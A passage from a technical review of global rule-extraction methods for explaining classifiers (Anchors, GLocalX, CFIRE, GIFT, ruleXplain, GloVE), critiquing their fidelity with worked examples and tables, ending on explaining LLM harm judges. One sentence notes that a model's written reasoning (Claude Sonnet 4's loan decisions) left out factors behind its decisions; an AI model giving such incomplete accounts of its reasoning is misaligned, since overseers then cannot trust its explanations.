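| Attempted, anchor | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |
| Seconds per prediction, LIME | 28.5 | 24.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
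| Seconds per prediction, anchor | 13.0 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The figures with explanations are for the first explanation, and the share correct counts only the cases that students attempted. On the income data, students with LIME scores got roughly 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong, while those with an anchor got 43% right and none wrong. So the main benefit of anchors was that students knew when not to guess, because an anchor makes no prediction for a case that doesn't meet its conditions. The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the re-arrest data, students were right 95.8% of the time with anchors and 72.9% with LIME scores, but on the income data LIME was slightly ahead, with 89.9% to 87.4% for anchors.

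### Words that disappear from an anchor

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) analysed how Anchors behaves on text and found that the released software differs from the published description. By default, the software gives each word outside the anchor a one-half probability of being replaced with the token "UNK", which produces meaningless sentences. It also looks for the shortest anchor instead of measuring coverage.

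These choices can remove a necessary word from the explanation. Suppose a model rates a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the software correctly returns the anchor {very, good}. But if a review contains "very" five times, the chance that the edits remove all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The anchor {good} then has a precision of about 97%, which passes the 95% threshold, and the software chooses it because it is shorter. With four occurrences, the chance is 6.25%, so {good} misses the threshold. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the software, "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor once they added the fifth occurrence.

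The anchor {good} is accurate for edited copies of that one review but false as a general rule, since the model would not rate "The food is good" as positive. Anyone who collects anchors into a global rule set should therefore measure each anchor's precision again on other real inputs.

Another problem is that when the model is very confident, many different anchors pass the threshold, and the software picks among them almost at random. Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between anchors for a simple linear model and the words that contributed most to its answer. On Yelp reviews, the overlap averaged 0.80 when the model's confidence was below 75%, so anchors for these less confident predictions largely picked out the words the model relied on. Across all positive reviews, the average was only 0.35.

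### Joining and cutting rules

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) puts the local-first proposal into practice by rewriting rules as it merges them. It starts with one LORE rule per case. At each step, it merges the two rules or groups of rules with the largest share of cases in common. It keeps the merger only if a score that rewards fidelity and short rules is no worse than before. When no merger meets this condition, it stops and discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

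Two rules with the same answer are joined by keeping only the features that both mention and widening the ranges to include both. Take these two invented rules:

- If the applicant is 50 or over and is a clerk, deny.
- If the applicant is 40 or over and asks for more than 5,000, deny.

Joining the two rules gives "if the applicant is 40 or over, deny", because only age appears in both. The new rule covers a 45-year-old manager who asks for 1,000, although neither original rule did. Joining also fills gaps between ranges, so if one rule covers ages 20–25 and another covers ages 40–45, the joined rule covers ages 20–45. Each join is a guess about cases that no local rule described, and the fidelity score tests that guess only on the available data.

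When two rules give different answers for the same case, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and cuts back the other. The example that Setzu and colleagues give has a denial rule for unemployed people and an acceptance rule for managers, which could never apply to the same person. Without the jobs, the two rules do conflict:

- If the applicant is 25 or over and asks for at least 10,000, deny.
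- If the applicant is 20 or over and asks for more than 8,000, accept.

If the denial rule has higher fidelity, GLocalX removes its range from the acceptance rule one feature at a time. What remains is "if the applicant is 20–25 and asks for 8,000–10,000, accept". This cuts away much more than the overlap:

| Age | Amount | Denial rule applies | Acceptance rule applied before | Acceptance rule applies after |
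|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 22 | 20,000 | No | Yes | No |
| 40 | 9,000 | No | Yes | No |
| 40 | 20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The rules disagreed only about the last applicant, but no rule now covers the two in the middle. GLocalX assigns such cases the majority class by default. If several rules still apply to a case, it uses the most accurate one.

#### Fewer rules, similar fidelity

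Despite these losses, merging worked better than simply pooling all the local rules. The table shows fidelity on new cases, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Data | Model | All local rules | GLocalX | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Random forest | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.870 (6) | 0.906 (452) |
| Income | Neural network | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.912 (5) | 0.917 (1,068) |
| Tax fraud | Random forest | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.854 (26) | 0.853 (976) |
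| German credit | Random forest | 0.766 (210) | 0.786 (2) | 0.830 (76) |

Setzu and colleagues conclude that the local rules contain misleading detail that merging removes. Keeping more of the merged rules could also lower fidelity. For the reoffending model, fidelity was 0.829 with 27 rules and 0.873 with 9. They suggest this happens because GLocalX checks rules on small batches of data and sometimes keeps a rule that did well on only one batch.

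Some of these fidelity figures may be less impressive than they look. On the German credit data and for all three models of income, the pooled local rules and a version of GLocalX that ran without the original data had identical fidelity. Rule sets of such different sizes would have the same fidelity if both almost always gave the most common answer. If so, always predicting that answer would have a fidelity of about 0.88 to the neural network in the table, and the five merged rules add only about three percentage points.

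Three of the six rules for the reoffending model are narrower versions of other rules that make the same prediction, so they cover no additional people and can affect the result only when rules conflict. As printed, one rule predicts that men under 45 with four or more prior offences won't reoffend. But the people whom the rules classify as likely to reoffend average 9.9 prior offences, compared with 2.8 for the rest, so the paper may have swapped the labels.

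### Boxes around cases with the same answer

*CFIRE* takes a more cautious approach to generalising. It draws each rule tightly around cases that the model has actually classified, so no range extends beyond the observed values. A rule of this kind is a box, because it sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature it mentions. The method handles each answer separately:

1. Collect the inputs to which the model gives that answer.
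2. For each input, score the features with a local explainer such as LIME or SHAP. Mark a feature as important if it has more than 1% of the total score, ignoring plus and minus signs.
3. Find the sets of features that are often important together.
4. For each set, take the inputs for which all its features are important and draw the smallest box around them. If the box also contains inputs with other answers, use a decision tree to split it into smaller boxes.
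5. Choose boxes greedily until they cover the inputs from step 1.

The global rule is then "if the input falls in any of these boxes, the model gives this answer".

#### Frequent and closed sets

Step 3 borrows a technique that shops use to find products people buy together. A set of features is frequent if it appears in at least a chosen share of the inputs. In the example in *CFIRE*, the share is one half and there are six inputs. The letters could stand for five features of a loan application: age (*a*), balance (*b*), car (*c*), debts (*d*) and earnings (*e*). Suppose a model denied six applications, and the explainer marked these features as important:

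*bce*, *abde*, *abde*, *abce*, *abcde*, *bcd*

A set must appear in at least three applications to be frequent. The set *bde* qualifies because it appears in the second, third and fifth. Altogether 19 sets are frequent, but many of them are redundant. In all three applications where balance, debts and earnings matter, age matters too, so *bde* and *abde* pick out the same applications. A frequent set is closed if adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs it appears in. By this test *abde* is closed and *bde* isn't. The 19 frequent sets reduce to 7 closed ones:

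| Closed set | Applications | Frequent sets it replaces or includes |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 6 | *b* |
| *be* | 5 | *e*, *be* |
| *abe* | 4 | *a*, *ab*, *ae*, *abe* |
| *bc* | 4 | *c*, *bc* |
| *bd* | 4 | *d*, *bd* |
| *bce* | 3 | *ce*, *bce* |
| *abde* | 3 | *ad*, *de*, *abd*, *ade*, *bde*, *abde* |

The saving grows quickly with the number of features, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. A frequent set of 20 features has more than a million subsets. CEGA, an earlier method that kept all frequent sets, had to limit them to three features in practice. Each of its rules could therefore restrict at most three features, and the rules tended to be too general. A closed set is the largest in its group, so it gives the most specific box.

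In the example, the set *bd* appears in four of the denied applications. If those applicants have balances of 0–900 and debts of 3,000–9,000, these ranges form the box. An approved applicant with a balance of 800 and debts of 3,500 would also fall inside, so the decision tree would try to split the box. CFIRE avoids extrapolating on the features it uses, but it can still extrapolate on the ones it leaves out. This box doesn't limit age, car or earnings, so an applicant with very high earnings could fall inside it.

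### Results on 700 models

The CFIRE paper tests its method on 14 datasets, seven with two possible answers and seven with more. For each dataset, it trains 50 neural networks of similar accuracy, 700 in all. It builds the rules from one part of the data and tests them on another.

They compared CFIRE with two versions of Anchors. One could choose only as many rules as CFIRE had used, and the other could add rules until they covered as many inputs as possible. The table gives averages over 50 models for five of the datasets. Each cell shows F1, precision and the number of rules. F1 combines precision with the share of the cases they should cover that the rules get right, so it falls when rules leave cases unanswered.

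| Data | CFIRE | Anchors, same number | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 0.86 / 0.89 / 14 | 0.56 / 0.80 / 14 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 68 |
| Spam | 0.87 / 0.90 / 9 | 0.45 / 0.70 / 9 | 0.76 / 0.76 / 22 |
| Beans | 0.91 / 0.93 / 35 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 35 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 64 |
| Wine | 0.66 / 0.85 / 4 | 0.50 / 0.88 / 4 | 0.87 / 0.95 / 10 |
| Vehicles | 0.55 / 0.61 / 19 | 0.57 / 0.72 / 19 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 37 |

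With the same number of rules, CFIRE had a higher average F1 than Anchors on 13 of the 14 datasets, although on five of them the difference was within the variation between models. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, but used 2.2 times as many rules on average. CFIRE was also much faster on large tables, taking about three minutes to extract rules for a spam model, while Anchors took more than two hours.

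Anchors often failed to describe every answer. A rule set counted as complete if it had at least one rule for each answer and was more precise than chance. CFIRE produced a complete rule set for 687 of the 700 models. Anchors did so for 136 models when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 635 without a limit.

The comparison at equal size somewhat favours CFIRE, because the size limit was based on what CFIRE needed. CFIRE could also use three local explainers and keep the best result. For the vehicle models, about four in ten of the answers its rules predicted were wrong.

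### When explainers disagree

CFIRE can use scores from any local explainer, so the researchers tested how much the choice of explainer affects the final rules. They tried LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. Earlier work had found that explainers often give different reasons for the same prediction and that none is consistently best.

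In one example, a model predicts whether people will donate blood. The researchers built two rule sets for it, using the total amount each person had given and the months since their first and last donations:

| Scores from | Predicts no donation | Predicts a donation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Total of 250–4,250 | Last gave 1–4 months ago, total of 1,250–8,500 | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | Last gave 0–23 months ago, first gave 2–98 months ago | Total of 4,625–8,500 | 0.895 |

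For someone who has given a total of 4,500, most recently 2 months ago and first 50 months ago, the LIME-based rules predict a donation and the other set doesn't. The last donation appears only in the rule for donors in one set and only in the rule for non-donors in the other. The two sets have almost equal F1 scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. An investigator would learn more by running the model on people for whom the sets disagree than on more people for whom they agree.

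The choice of explainer also often affected how good the rules were. For the wine models, average F1 was 0.70 with LIME, 0.66 with KernelSHAP and 0.40 with Integrated Gradients. At least one explainer led to an adequate rule set for 696 models, but only 120 of these had a single explainer that came first on size, coverage, precision and F1.

CFIRE builds a rule set from each explainer and keeps the one that best matches the model on the inputs used to build it. When there are few inputs, this can select a worse rule set. On a radar dataset with only 71 such inputs, rules based on LIME had an average F1 of 0.86, but the rule sets CFIRE chose averaged 0.75.

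Choosing a rule set by accuracy can mislead, because a rule set can match a model's answers while relying on different features, as Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) point out in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*. *CFIRE* gives evidence of a related mismatch between rules and the scores they came from. On one breast cancer dataset, LIME-based rules had an F1 of 0.82, yet for a typical case, only 31% of the features in the rules that applied were ones LIME had marked as important. With Integrated Gradients the figure was 98%, but that shows only that the rules are faithful to the explainer, not that the explainer is faithful to the model. Editing the features in question would test the explainer's faithfulness more directly.

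### When equally accurate models need different rules

Two models can be equally accurate but reach their answers in different ways, which is called the Rashomon effect, so the researchers trained 50 networks on each dataset. On the home-loan data, the networks were almost equally accurate, at about 73%, and CFIRE's rules described them about equally well, with an average F1 of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.02. But the number of rules varied widely, with an average of 14 and a standard deviation of nearly 11.

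The researchers take this as a sign that CFIRE adapts to each model, but part of the variation comes from switching between explainers. When they used KernelSHAP for every home-loan model, the rule sets averaged 23 rules with a standard deviation of 7. With LIME, they averaged 8 rules with a standard deviation of 5. On the spam data, using only Integrated Gradients reduced the standard deviation from 7 rules to 1.3. Equally accurate models do seem to need different numbers of rules, but the differences are smaller than in the headline figures.

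The tests compared the number of rules for each model and how well those rules worked, but didn't check whether the same conditions recurred across models. The rules could therefore have differed even though the F1 scores were steady. An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that the conditions would often differ, since it found that one explainer is likely to give different explanations for two equally good models.

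Another network, just as accurate, might produce different rules, and how much this matters depends on what the rules are for. A bank auditing its own model needs rules for that model only, but it has to rebuild them whenever it retrains the model, even if accuracy stays the same. Someone who wants to learn what makes borrowers default can rely less on one model's rules, and would need to train several models and keep only the conditions that recur in most of them.

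## Can a language model propose the general rule?

SEAR, accumulated concept edits and CFIRE build rules from parts that someone defined in advance, such as words, labelled objects or columns in a table. A language model can instead read descriptions of many edits and propose a rule in ordinary English, perhaps about something nobody thought to label. The proposed rule may sound plausible but be false, so *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) tests each one by editing images and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

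### One image through four stages

The simplest trials use CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with up to ten coloured objects made of metal or rubber. In one trial, the researchers trained a classifier to answer 1 if a scene contained a red metal object and 0 if it didn't. GIFT had to find this rule without any information about what the two answers meant. Zablocki and colleagues show what happened to a scene that contained a small red metal block:

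1. An image generator changed the scene until the classifier's answer flipped. The block turned from metal to rubber, and the answer went from 1 to 0.
2. A captioning model compared the two images and reported that the red metal block had become rubber.
3. A language model read about 100 such captions, each marked with the direction of the flip, and listed the factors that appeared consistently. The prompt warned that some captions might be irrelevant or contradictory, and asked for factors that someone could check in an image.
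4. For each proposed concept, a question-answering model sorted 200 images into those with the concept and those without. An image editor removed it from the first group and added it to the second, and the classifier answered again.

The third stage needs many captions because one flip fits several rules. If a red metal ball turns brown and the answer flips, the classifier may have responded to the loss of a red object, the loss of a red metal object or the appearance of a brown one. In this trial, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object", each half of the true rule.

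For the first stage, the researchers used *OCTET* (2023), which changes the features that most influenced a decision. OCTET needs access to the classifier's internals, so GIFT as a whole does not treat the classifier as a black box. The later stages need only the classifier's answers.

### Two measures of a concept's effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

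CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

The first term is the classifier's average output with the concept added to every image *I*, and the second is its average output with the concept removed from every image. The word "do" means that the images are changed, not just sorted by what they already contain. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The classifier learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar didn't change its answer and the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an older measure based on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

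The second measure comes from Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000. They define the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, as the probability that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. In medicine nobody can observe this for one patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't. A classifier can process both versions of an image, so Zablocki and colleagues simply count:

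| Answer without the concept | Answer with the concept | Adds to | Contribution to CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | PNS for class 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | PNS for class 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Neither | 0 |

If *a* of the *n* images fall in the first row and *b* in the second, the PNS for class 1 is *a*/*n* and the PNS for class 0 is *b*/*n*. CaCE is the average of the last column, (*a* − *b*)/*n*, so

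CaCE = PNS for class 1 − PNS for class 0

For example, the researchers tested whether glasses affected a classifier that labels faces "old" (class 1) or "young" (class 0). The CaCE was 11.5% and the PNS for "old" was 16.0%, so the PNS for "young" was 4.5%. Out of 200 photographs, the classifier answered "old" only with glasses for 32 and only without glasses for 9, a difference of 23. In total, 41 answers changed, so the change rule "if someone adds or removes glasses, the answer changes" has a flip rate of 20.5%.

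CaCE alone can hide flips in opposite directions because they cancel out, just as a net figure for the effect of religion on loan approvals would. If all flips go in the same direction, the two measures are equal, as Tian and Pearl prove in general form.

### Planted rules in simple scenes

Zablocki and colleagues planted six rules, such as "cyan object" and "yellow rubber object", in classifiers of two designs, ResNet and ViT. In 11 of the 12 trials, the planted rule came out on top after the tests. The table shows some of the proposals for two of the ViT classifiers:

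| Planted rule | Proposed concept | Correlation score | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal object | Red metal object | 63.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| | Metal object | 0.3% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| | Red object | 40.1% | 43.4% | 43.9% |
| Metal object | Metal object | 83.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| | Red metal object | 14.7% | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| | Rubber object | 16.3% | 5.6% | 6.6% |

The correlation score, which the researchers call directed information, doesn't require edited inputs. It is the mutual information between the concept's presence and the classifier's answer, divided by the entropy of the concept's presence. A score of 100% means that the concept's presence can be inferred with certainty from the answer, and 0% means that the answer provides no information about it.

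For the second classifier, "metal object" beat "red metal object" by only half a percentage point of PNS, or about one image. The narrower concept scores almost as well because adding a red metal object to a scene without metal flips the answer just as any other metal object would. The correlation scores separate the two concepts easily, so they are worth reporting alongside the causal scores.

Scores from different classifiers are not comparable. The classifiers were 96–99% accurate, so with perfect editing a true rule should score close to 100%, but the true rules proposed by the language model scored only 24–72%. "Metal object" scored 24.2% on a ResNet classifier that followed exactly that rule, while the incomplete rule "red object" scored 42.9% on one that also required the object to be metal. A fixed pass mark therefore could not accept the true rule and reject the incomplete one.

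The trials were also easier than they might have been. The captioning model couldn't describe changes in shape or size, so the researchers planted only rules about colour and material. In two trials, the language model proposed only the correct concept, so there were no others to compare it with. In simple scenes with accurate captions, three image pairs were enough for the language model to propose the right rule.

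### Concepts that act together

The one failure was the ResNet trial with the red metal block. "Red object" had a CaCE of 42.9% and "metal object" 11.6%. When the researchers combined them by hand into "red metal object", the CaCE rose to 61.6%. The language model had proposed this combination for the ViT classifier with the same planted rule, so it was able to propose the concept. But testing can't make up for a missing proposal, because it can only reject bad ones.

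The tests could still have given a clearer warning that something was missing. PNS pools the effects of adding a concept and removing it, which differ when a rule is too broad or too narrow. For a classifier that looks for red metal objects, perfect edits would give:

| Proposed concept | Adding it to a class 0 scene | Removing it from a class 1 scene |
|---|---|---|
| Red metal object | Flips the answer | Flips the answer |
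| Red object (too broad) | Flips the answer only if the new object is metal | Flips the answer |
| Small red metal object (too narrow) | Flips the answer | Flips the answer only if no larger one remains |

If removal works much better than addition, the rule probably lacks a condition. Zablocki and colleagues define separate probabilities of necessity and sufficiency and combine them into PNS, but they report only PNS.

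A program could also test every pair of concepts. That would have taken one extra test in the failed trial, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of concepts. The 27 concepts that a language model proposed for the face classifier form 351 pairs, and testing each pair on 200 images would take about 70,000 edits. The researchers tried having a language model use the test scores to guide its next proposals, but the first results were unsatisfactory.

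#### Faces

For photographs of faces, the researchers used general-purpose captioning and editing models. They tested only concepts with a correlation score of at least 15%, which left 6 of the 27, and then combined those with a PNS of at least 5%:

| Concept tested for "old" | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% |
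| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Hairline + forehead | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Glasses + eyes | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| Glasses + hairline | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Glasses + forehead + eyes | 26.8% | 28.9% |

Zablocki and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't depend heavily on any one feature. Glasses are a partial exception, which the researchers attribute to a link between glasses and age in the training data. Testing concepts only one at a time would have missed most of what affects this classifier's decisions.

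But the comparison with single concepts is imperfect. Combined edits alter more of the face, so they can introduce more off-target changes, and the researchers report no control edit of the same size. The combined scores also seem to come from a different number of photographs, since 8.2% of 200 isn't a whole number.

The correlation filter could remove concepts that matter in combination. In the failed CLEVR trial, "metal object" was half the rule but had a correlation score of only 3.6%. A 15% threshold would have discarded it before anyone could combine it with "red object". On faces, the filter removed grey hair, which scored 12.3%, so nobody measured whether adding grey hair makes the classifier answer "old".

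### A planted bias in driving scenes

The third classifier looks at a photograph from a car's front camera and decides whether the car can turn right. OCTET had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles on the left, which should be irrelevant. GIFT ended with three strong explanations for that answer: dense traffic (CaCE 51%, PNS 53%), dense traffic in the left lane (45% and 47%) and dense traffic close to the car (27% and 29%).

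Other approaches did worse, including versions of GIFT without some of its stages:

| Approach | Found the left-lane bias? |
|---|---|
| People study photographs and the classifier's answers | No |
| A language model guesses likely biases from the task alone | No |
| GIFT with a separate caption for each image instead of captions of differences | No |
| People study the original and edited images side by side | 65% of them |
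| Full GIFT | Yes |

When the language model had to guess, it suggested rush hour, bad weather, pedestrians and even the driver's age, but not cars on the left. This failure supports starting from flips, because a list of expected biases will miss the ones nobody expects. Captions of differences mattered on CLEVR too. With separate captions, the language model found only 4 of the 12 planted rules. A caption of a whole scene mentions many things that stayed the same and may omit the one that changed.

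The driving result is less decisive than it looks in the table. The planted bias came second, behind "dense traffic", and an editor that adds dense traffic will often put cars in the left lane. Adding cars only to the right lane would show whether traffic in general matters. The captioning prompt may also have helped, because the first change listed in its one worked example was a car blocking the left lane. The researchers wrote that example by hand for a randomly selected image. The version with separate captions had no such example and used a different captioning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of describing differences.

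The captions were also noisier here than on CLEVR and sometimes described changes that hadn't happened. The language model needed at least 20 image pairs to find the bias reliably, and the main experiment used about 150.

### What the final test depends on

The final test can protect against rules that a language model invents only if two other models work correctly. The question-answering model has to recognise the concept. If it misses a red object, the editor adds a second one, the answer stays the same and a true rule's score falls. The editor has to change every instance of the concept and nothing else. To remove objects, GIFT draws a box around each one and paints over it with background. One missed object is enough to keep the old answer. This may be why "metal object" and "rubber object" scored so low, since many scenes probably contained several of each.

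Errors can also raise the score of a false rule. Adding or removing rubber objects should never affect a classifier that detects metal, yet "rubber object" had a CaCE of 5.6% for one such classifier and 8.6% for one that detects red metal. Every face concept except glasses scored 6.5% or less. Editing the faces required different models, so the error rate may differ, but the researchers report no equivalent check for faces.

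Goyal and colleagues propose two such checks. One measures the effect of a concept that must matter, such as the class itself, and the other measures the effect of a dummy concept that can't matter. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though an estimate that passes both may still be wrong.

They also show how much the design of the comparison can matter. In one experiment, they pasted an object into 99% of bathroom photographs and 1% of shower photographs, then trained a classifier to tell the rooms apart. Because they controlled the pasting, they could calculate the object's true effect, 0.694. They then estimated it with an image generator in two ways:

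| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Two generated images, one with the object and one without | 0.651 |
| The original photograph and one generated image | 0.345 |

The second comparison mixes the object's effect with the effects of everything else the generator changed. RATE addresses this problem by comparing two rewrites. On coloured digits the two designs gave similar results, so the error depends on how well the generator reproduces the image. GIFT also compares originals with edited images, so it could use the same solution as RATE.

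*GIFT* uses edited images to test a textual explanation. The newer *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) instead measures, in the classifier's feature space, how strongly the text's concept influences the prediction. This avoids badly edited images but requires access to the classifier's internals.

### Testing rules by generating new inputs

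Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026), in *Causality by Abstraction*, have a language model write condition rules and then use them to create inputs. Their method, ruleXplain, explains simulators whose inputs and outputs are time series. One simulator turns testing rates for people with and without symptoms into daily infections over 100 days. The other turns outdoor temperature and sunlight into a supermarket's electricity use over 100 hours.

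GIFT starts from small changes that flip an answer, while ruleXplain starts from large changes that leave the output almost the same:

1. Choose a target output, such as the infection curve for spring 2020.
2. Search for 20 inputs that differ from one another but all produce nearly that curve. Group similar ones and keep one from each group.
3. Give these to GPT-4.1 as plain numbers, with no mention of epidemics or electricity, and ask for rules in a fixed vocabulary.
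4. Have GPT-4.1 write a new input that follows the rules, and run the simulator on it.
5. If the output is too far from the target, show GPT-4.1 the mismatch, have it revise the rules and return to step 4.

One of the final rules for the epidemic is

□[28, 42] (SharpSpike(*X*ₛ) ∧ Low(*X*ₐ)) → ◇[43, 57] PostPeak(*Y*)

Here *X*ₛ is the testing rate for people with symptoms, *X*ₐ is the rate for people without them, and *Y* is the number of infections. The square means "throughout this period" and the diamond means "at some time in this period". If testing of people with symptoms spikes on days 28–42 while other testing stays low, infections enter their post-peak phase at some point between days 43 and 57.

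Repeated revision brought the simulated curves closer to the target. Biswas and colleagues then tested whether the rules contained useful information. GPT-4.1 produced its least accurate curves with neither rules nor examples, and much better ones with the rules alone. Adding the examples slightly improved the infection results but made the electricity results less flexible. The epidemic rules also worked reasonably well for two new infection curves, while a deliberately wrong set, with some relationships reversed or replaced, did much worse.

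These tests show that following the rules is roughly sufficient to reproduce a curve, but not that any condition is necessary. The search in step 2 finds different inputs with the same result. Even without rules, the main phases came at about the right times, probably because the researchers fixed the infection rate, which largely determines the timing. The post-peak phase might therefore arrive on days 43–57 whether or not testing spikes. Someone could test this by removing only the spike and rerunning the simulator, as GIFT does with concepts in images.

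The rules are also tied to particular times. The electricity set has 13 rules but only five distinct combinations of input trends and output phase. "Low temperature and low sunlight lead to a decline" appears five times with different hours. Merging the repeats would give shorter and more general rules, which the researchers could then test on other days.

Unlike GIFT, ruleXplain has a feedback loop, but it still relies on people. The researchers told GPT-4.1 whether the inputs and output rise together or move in opposite directions, and during revision they added hints by hand, for example that the inputs should not oscillate. GPT-4.1 both wrote and interpreted the rules. Terms such as "moderate" and "slow rise" are vague, so another model or a person might follow the same rules and produce a different curve.

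## Do rules recover what drives a language model's output?

To write rules about a language model, researchers must first choose what the rules will refer to, because a typed question doesn't have columns like a loan application or objects with known colours like a CLEVR scene. GloVE uses a second language model to name the concepts in each text. Its developers tested it mainly by measuring how often its rules agree with the model they describe. RuleSHAP scores every topic on a fixed list of properties, such as how common or controversial it is. Its developer tested it by planting rules in models and trying to recover them, as Zablocki and colleagues did for GIFT.

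### Explaining a judge of harmful text

Companies use language models to judge whether text is harmful, often to filter what another model reads or writes. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) looked for the general rules behind two such judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. According to the model card for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, the version they used, the judge answers only "Yes" or "No", so it gives no reasons. IBM has since released a version that can write out its reasoning, but written reasoning can leave out factors that affected the decision, as Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions showed.

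Gajcin and colleagues start with local rules, which they produce with a method called CLoVE. In their example, the judge wrongly labels this question harmful: "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" CLoVE explains the verdict in three steps:

1. A separate language model writes reasons for each possible verdict and condenses them into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict. "Cut off" pushed it towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
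3. A language model checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts that they don't support.

The resulting rule is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". The DESPITE part makes the rule more useful than a plain list of reasons because it can show that the judge's criteria lack an exception, such as one for cooking.

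The third step guards against invented concepts, but it is a weak test of what the judge responds to. Gajcin and colleagues describe the surviving concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", yet CLoVE never edits a concept to see whether the verdict flips. It edits only words, when LIME deletes them at random. "Cut off" supports "distressing imagery" in the sense that a reader can see the connection, but the judge may react to the phrase "cut off" wherever it appears. Two edits would help to separate these possibilities:

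| Edited question | Verdict if the judge responds to the imagery | Verdict if it responds to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| How do I cut off the ends of some beans I am cooking? | Harmless | Harmful |
| How do I remove the heads of some fish I am cooking? | Harmful | Harmless |

### Merging the judge's local rules

GloVE merges the local rules in a network where each node is a concept and links connect a rule's BECAUSE concepts to its DESPITE concepts. In each round, a language model suggests several labels for a group of similar concepts that support the same verdict, such as "stabbing", "cutting off heads" and "beating someone up". A program called FactReasoner then estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts into it and redirects their links.

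This check prevents a label from covering concepts that don't belong under it, but vague labels pass it more easily. "Cutting off heads" implies "violence", but it also implies "sensitive topic", as does almost anything a judge might call harmful. The check can't detect that a label has become too broad, because it only tests whether the concept implies the label, not the reverse. Small errors can also build up. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the final labels follow from the original concepts, but it shrinks with every round. If each merger is only required to hold with probability 0.9, five rounds multiply the limit by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

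After the last round, each remaining concept gives one rule, such as "harmful if violence, despite a fictional setting or cooking". GloVE therefore can't express a rule that needs two BECAUSE concepts together. If the judge labels a request harmful only when it both asks for instructions and involves weapons, GloVE can produce one rule about instructions and another about weapons, but both are too broad.

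The DESPITE part also changes meaning between local and global rules. In a local rule, it lists considerations that failed to change the verdict. When Gajcin and colleagues apply a global rule, they require the text to contain the BECAUSE concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts. A plain threat with no fictional setting and no cooking would therefore not trigger the example rule, although it is a clearer case of harm than the texts that do. The network may also contain the reverse rule, "harmless if cooking, despite violence", learned from questions that the judge allowed. Both rules would then apply to the question about fish and give opposite answers.

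### Fidelity and the constant answer

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, a method that Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) proposed in *From large language models to small logic programs*. GELPE uses a local explainer to find the most important words in a set of texts. It then records which of these words each text contains and which pairs of them appear close together, and fits a decision tree to the model's answers. The tree gives rules about keywords, such as "if the text contains 'kill' and not 'game', the model answers 'harmful'". Like CFIRE's rules, GELPE's depend on the choice of local explainer, because most of the seven that Agiollo and colleagues compared agreed only loosely with one another.

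The table shows how often each method's rules gave the same verdict as the judge:

| Data | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
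| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

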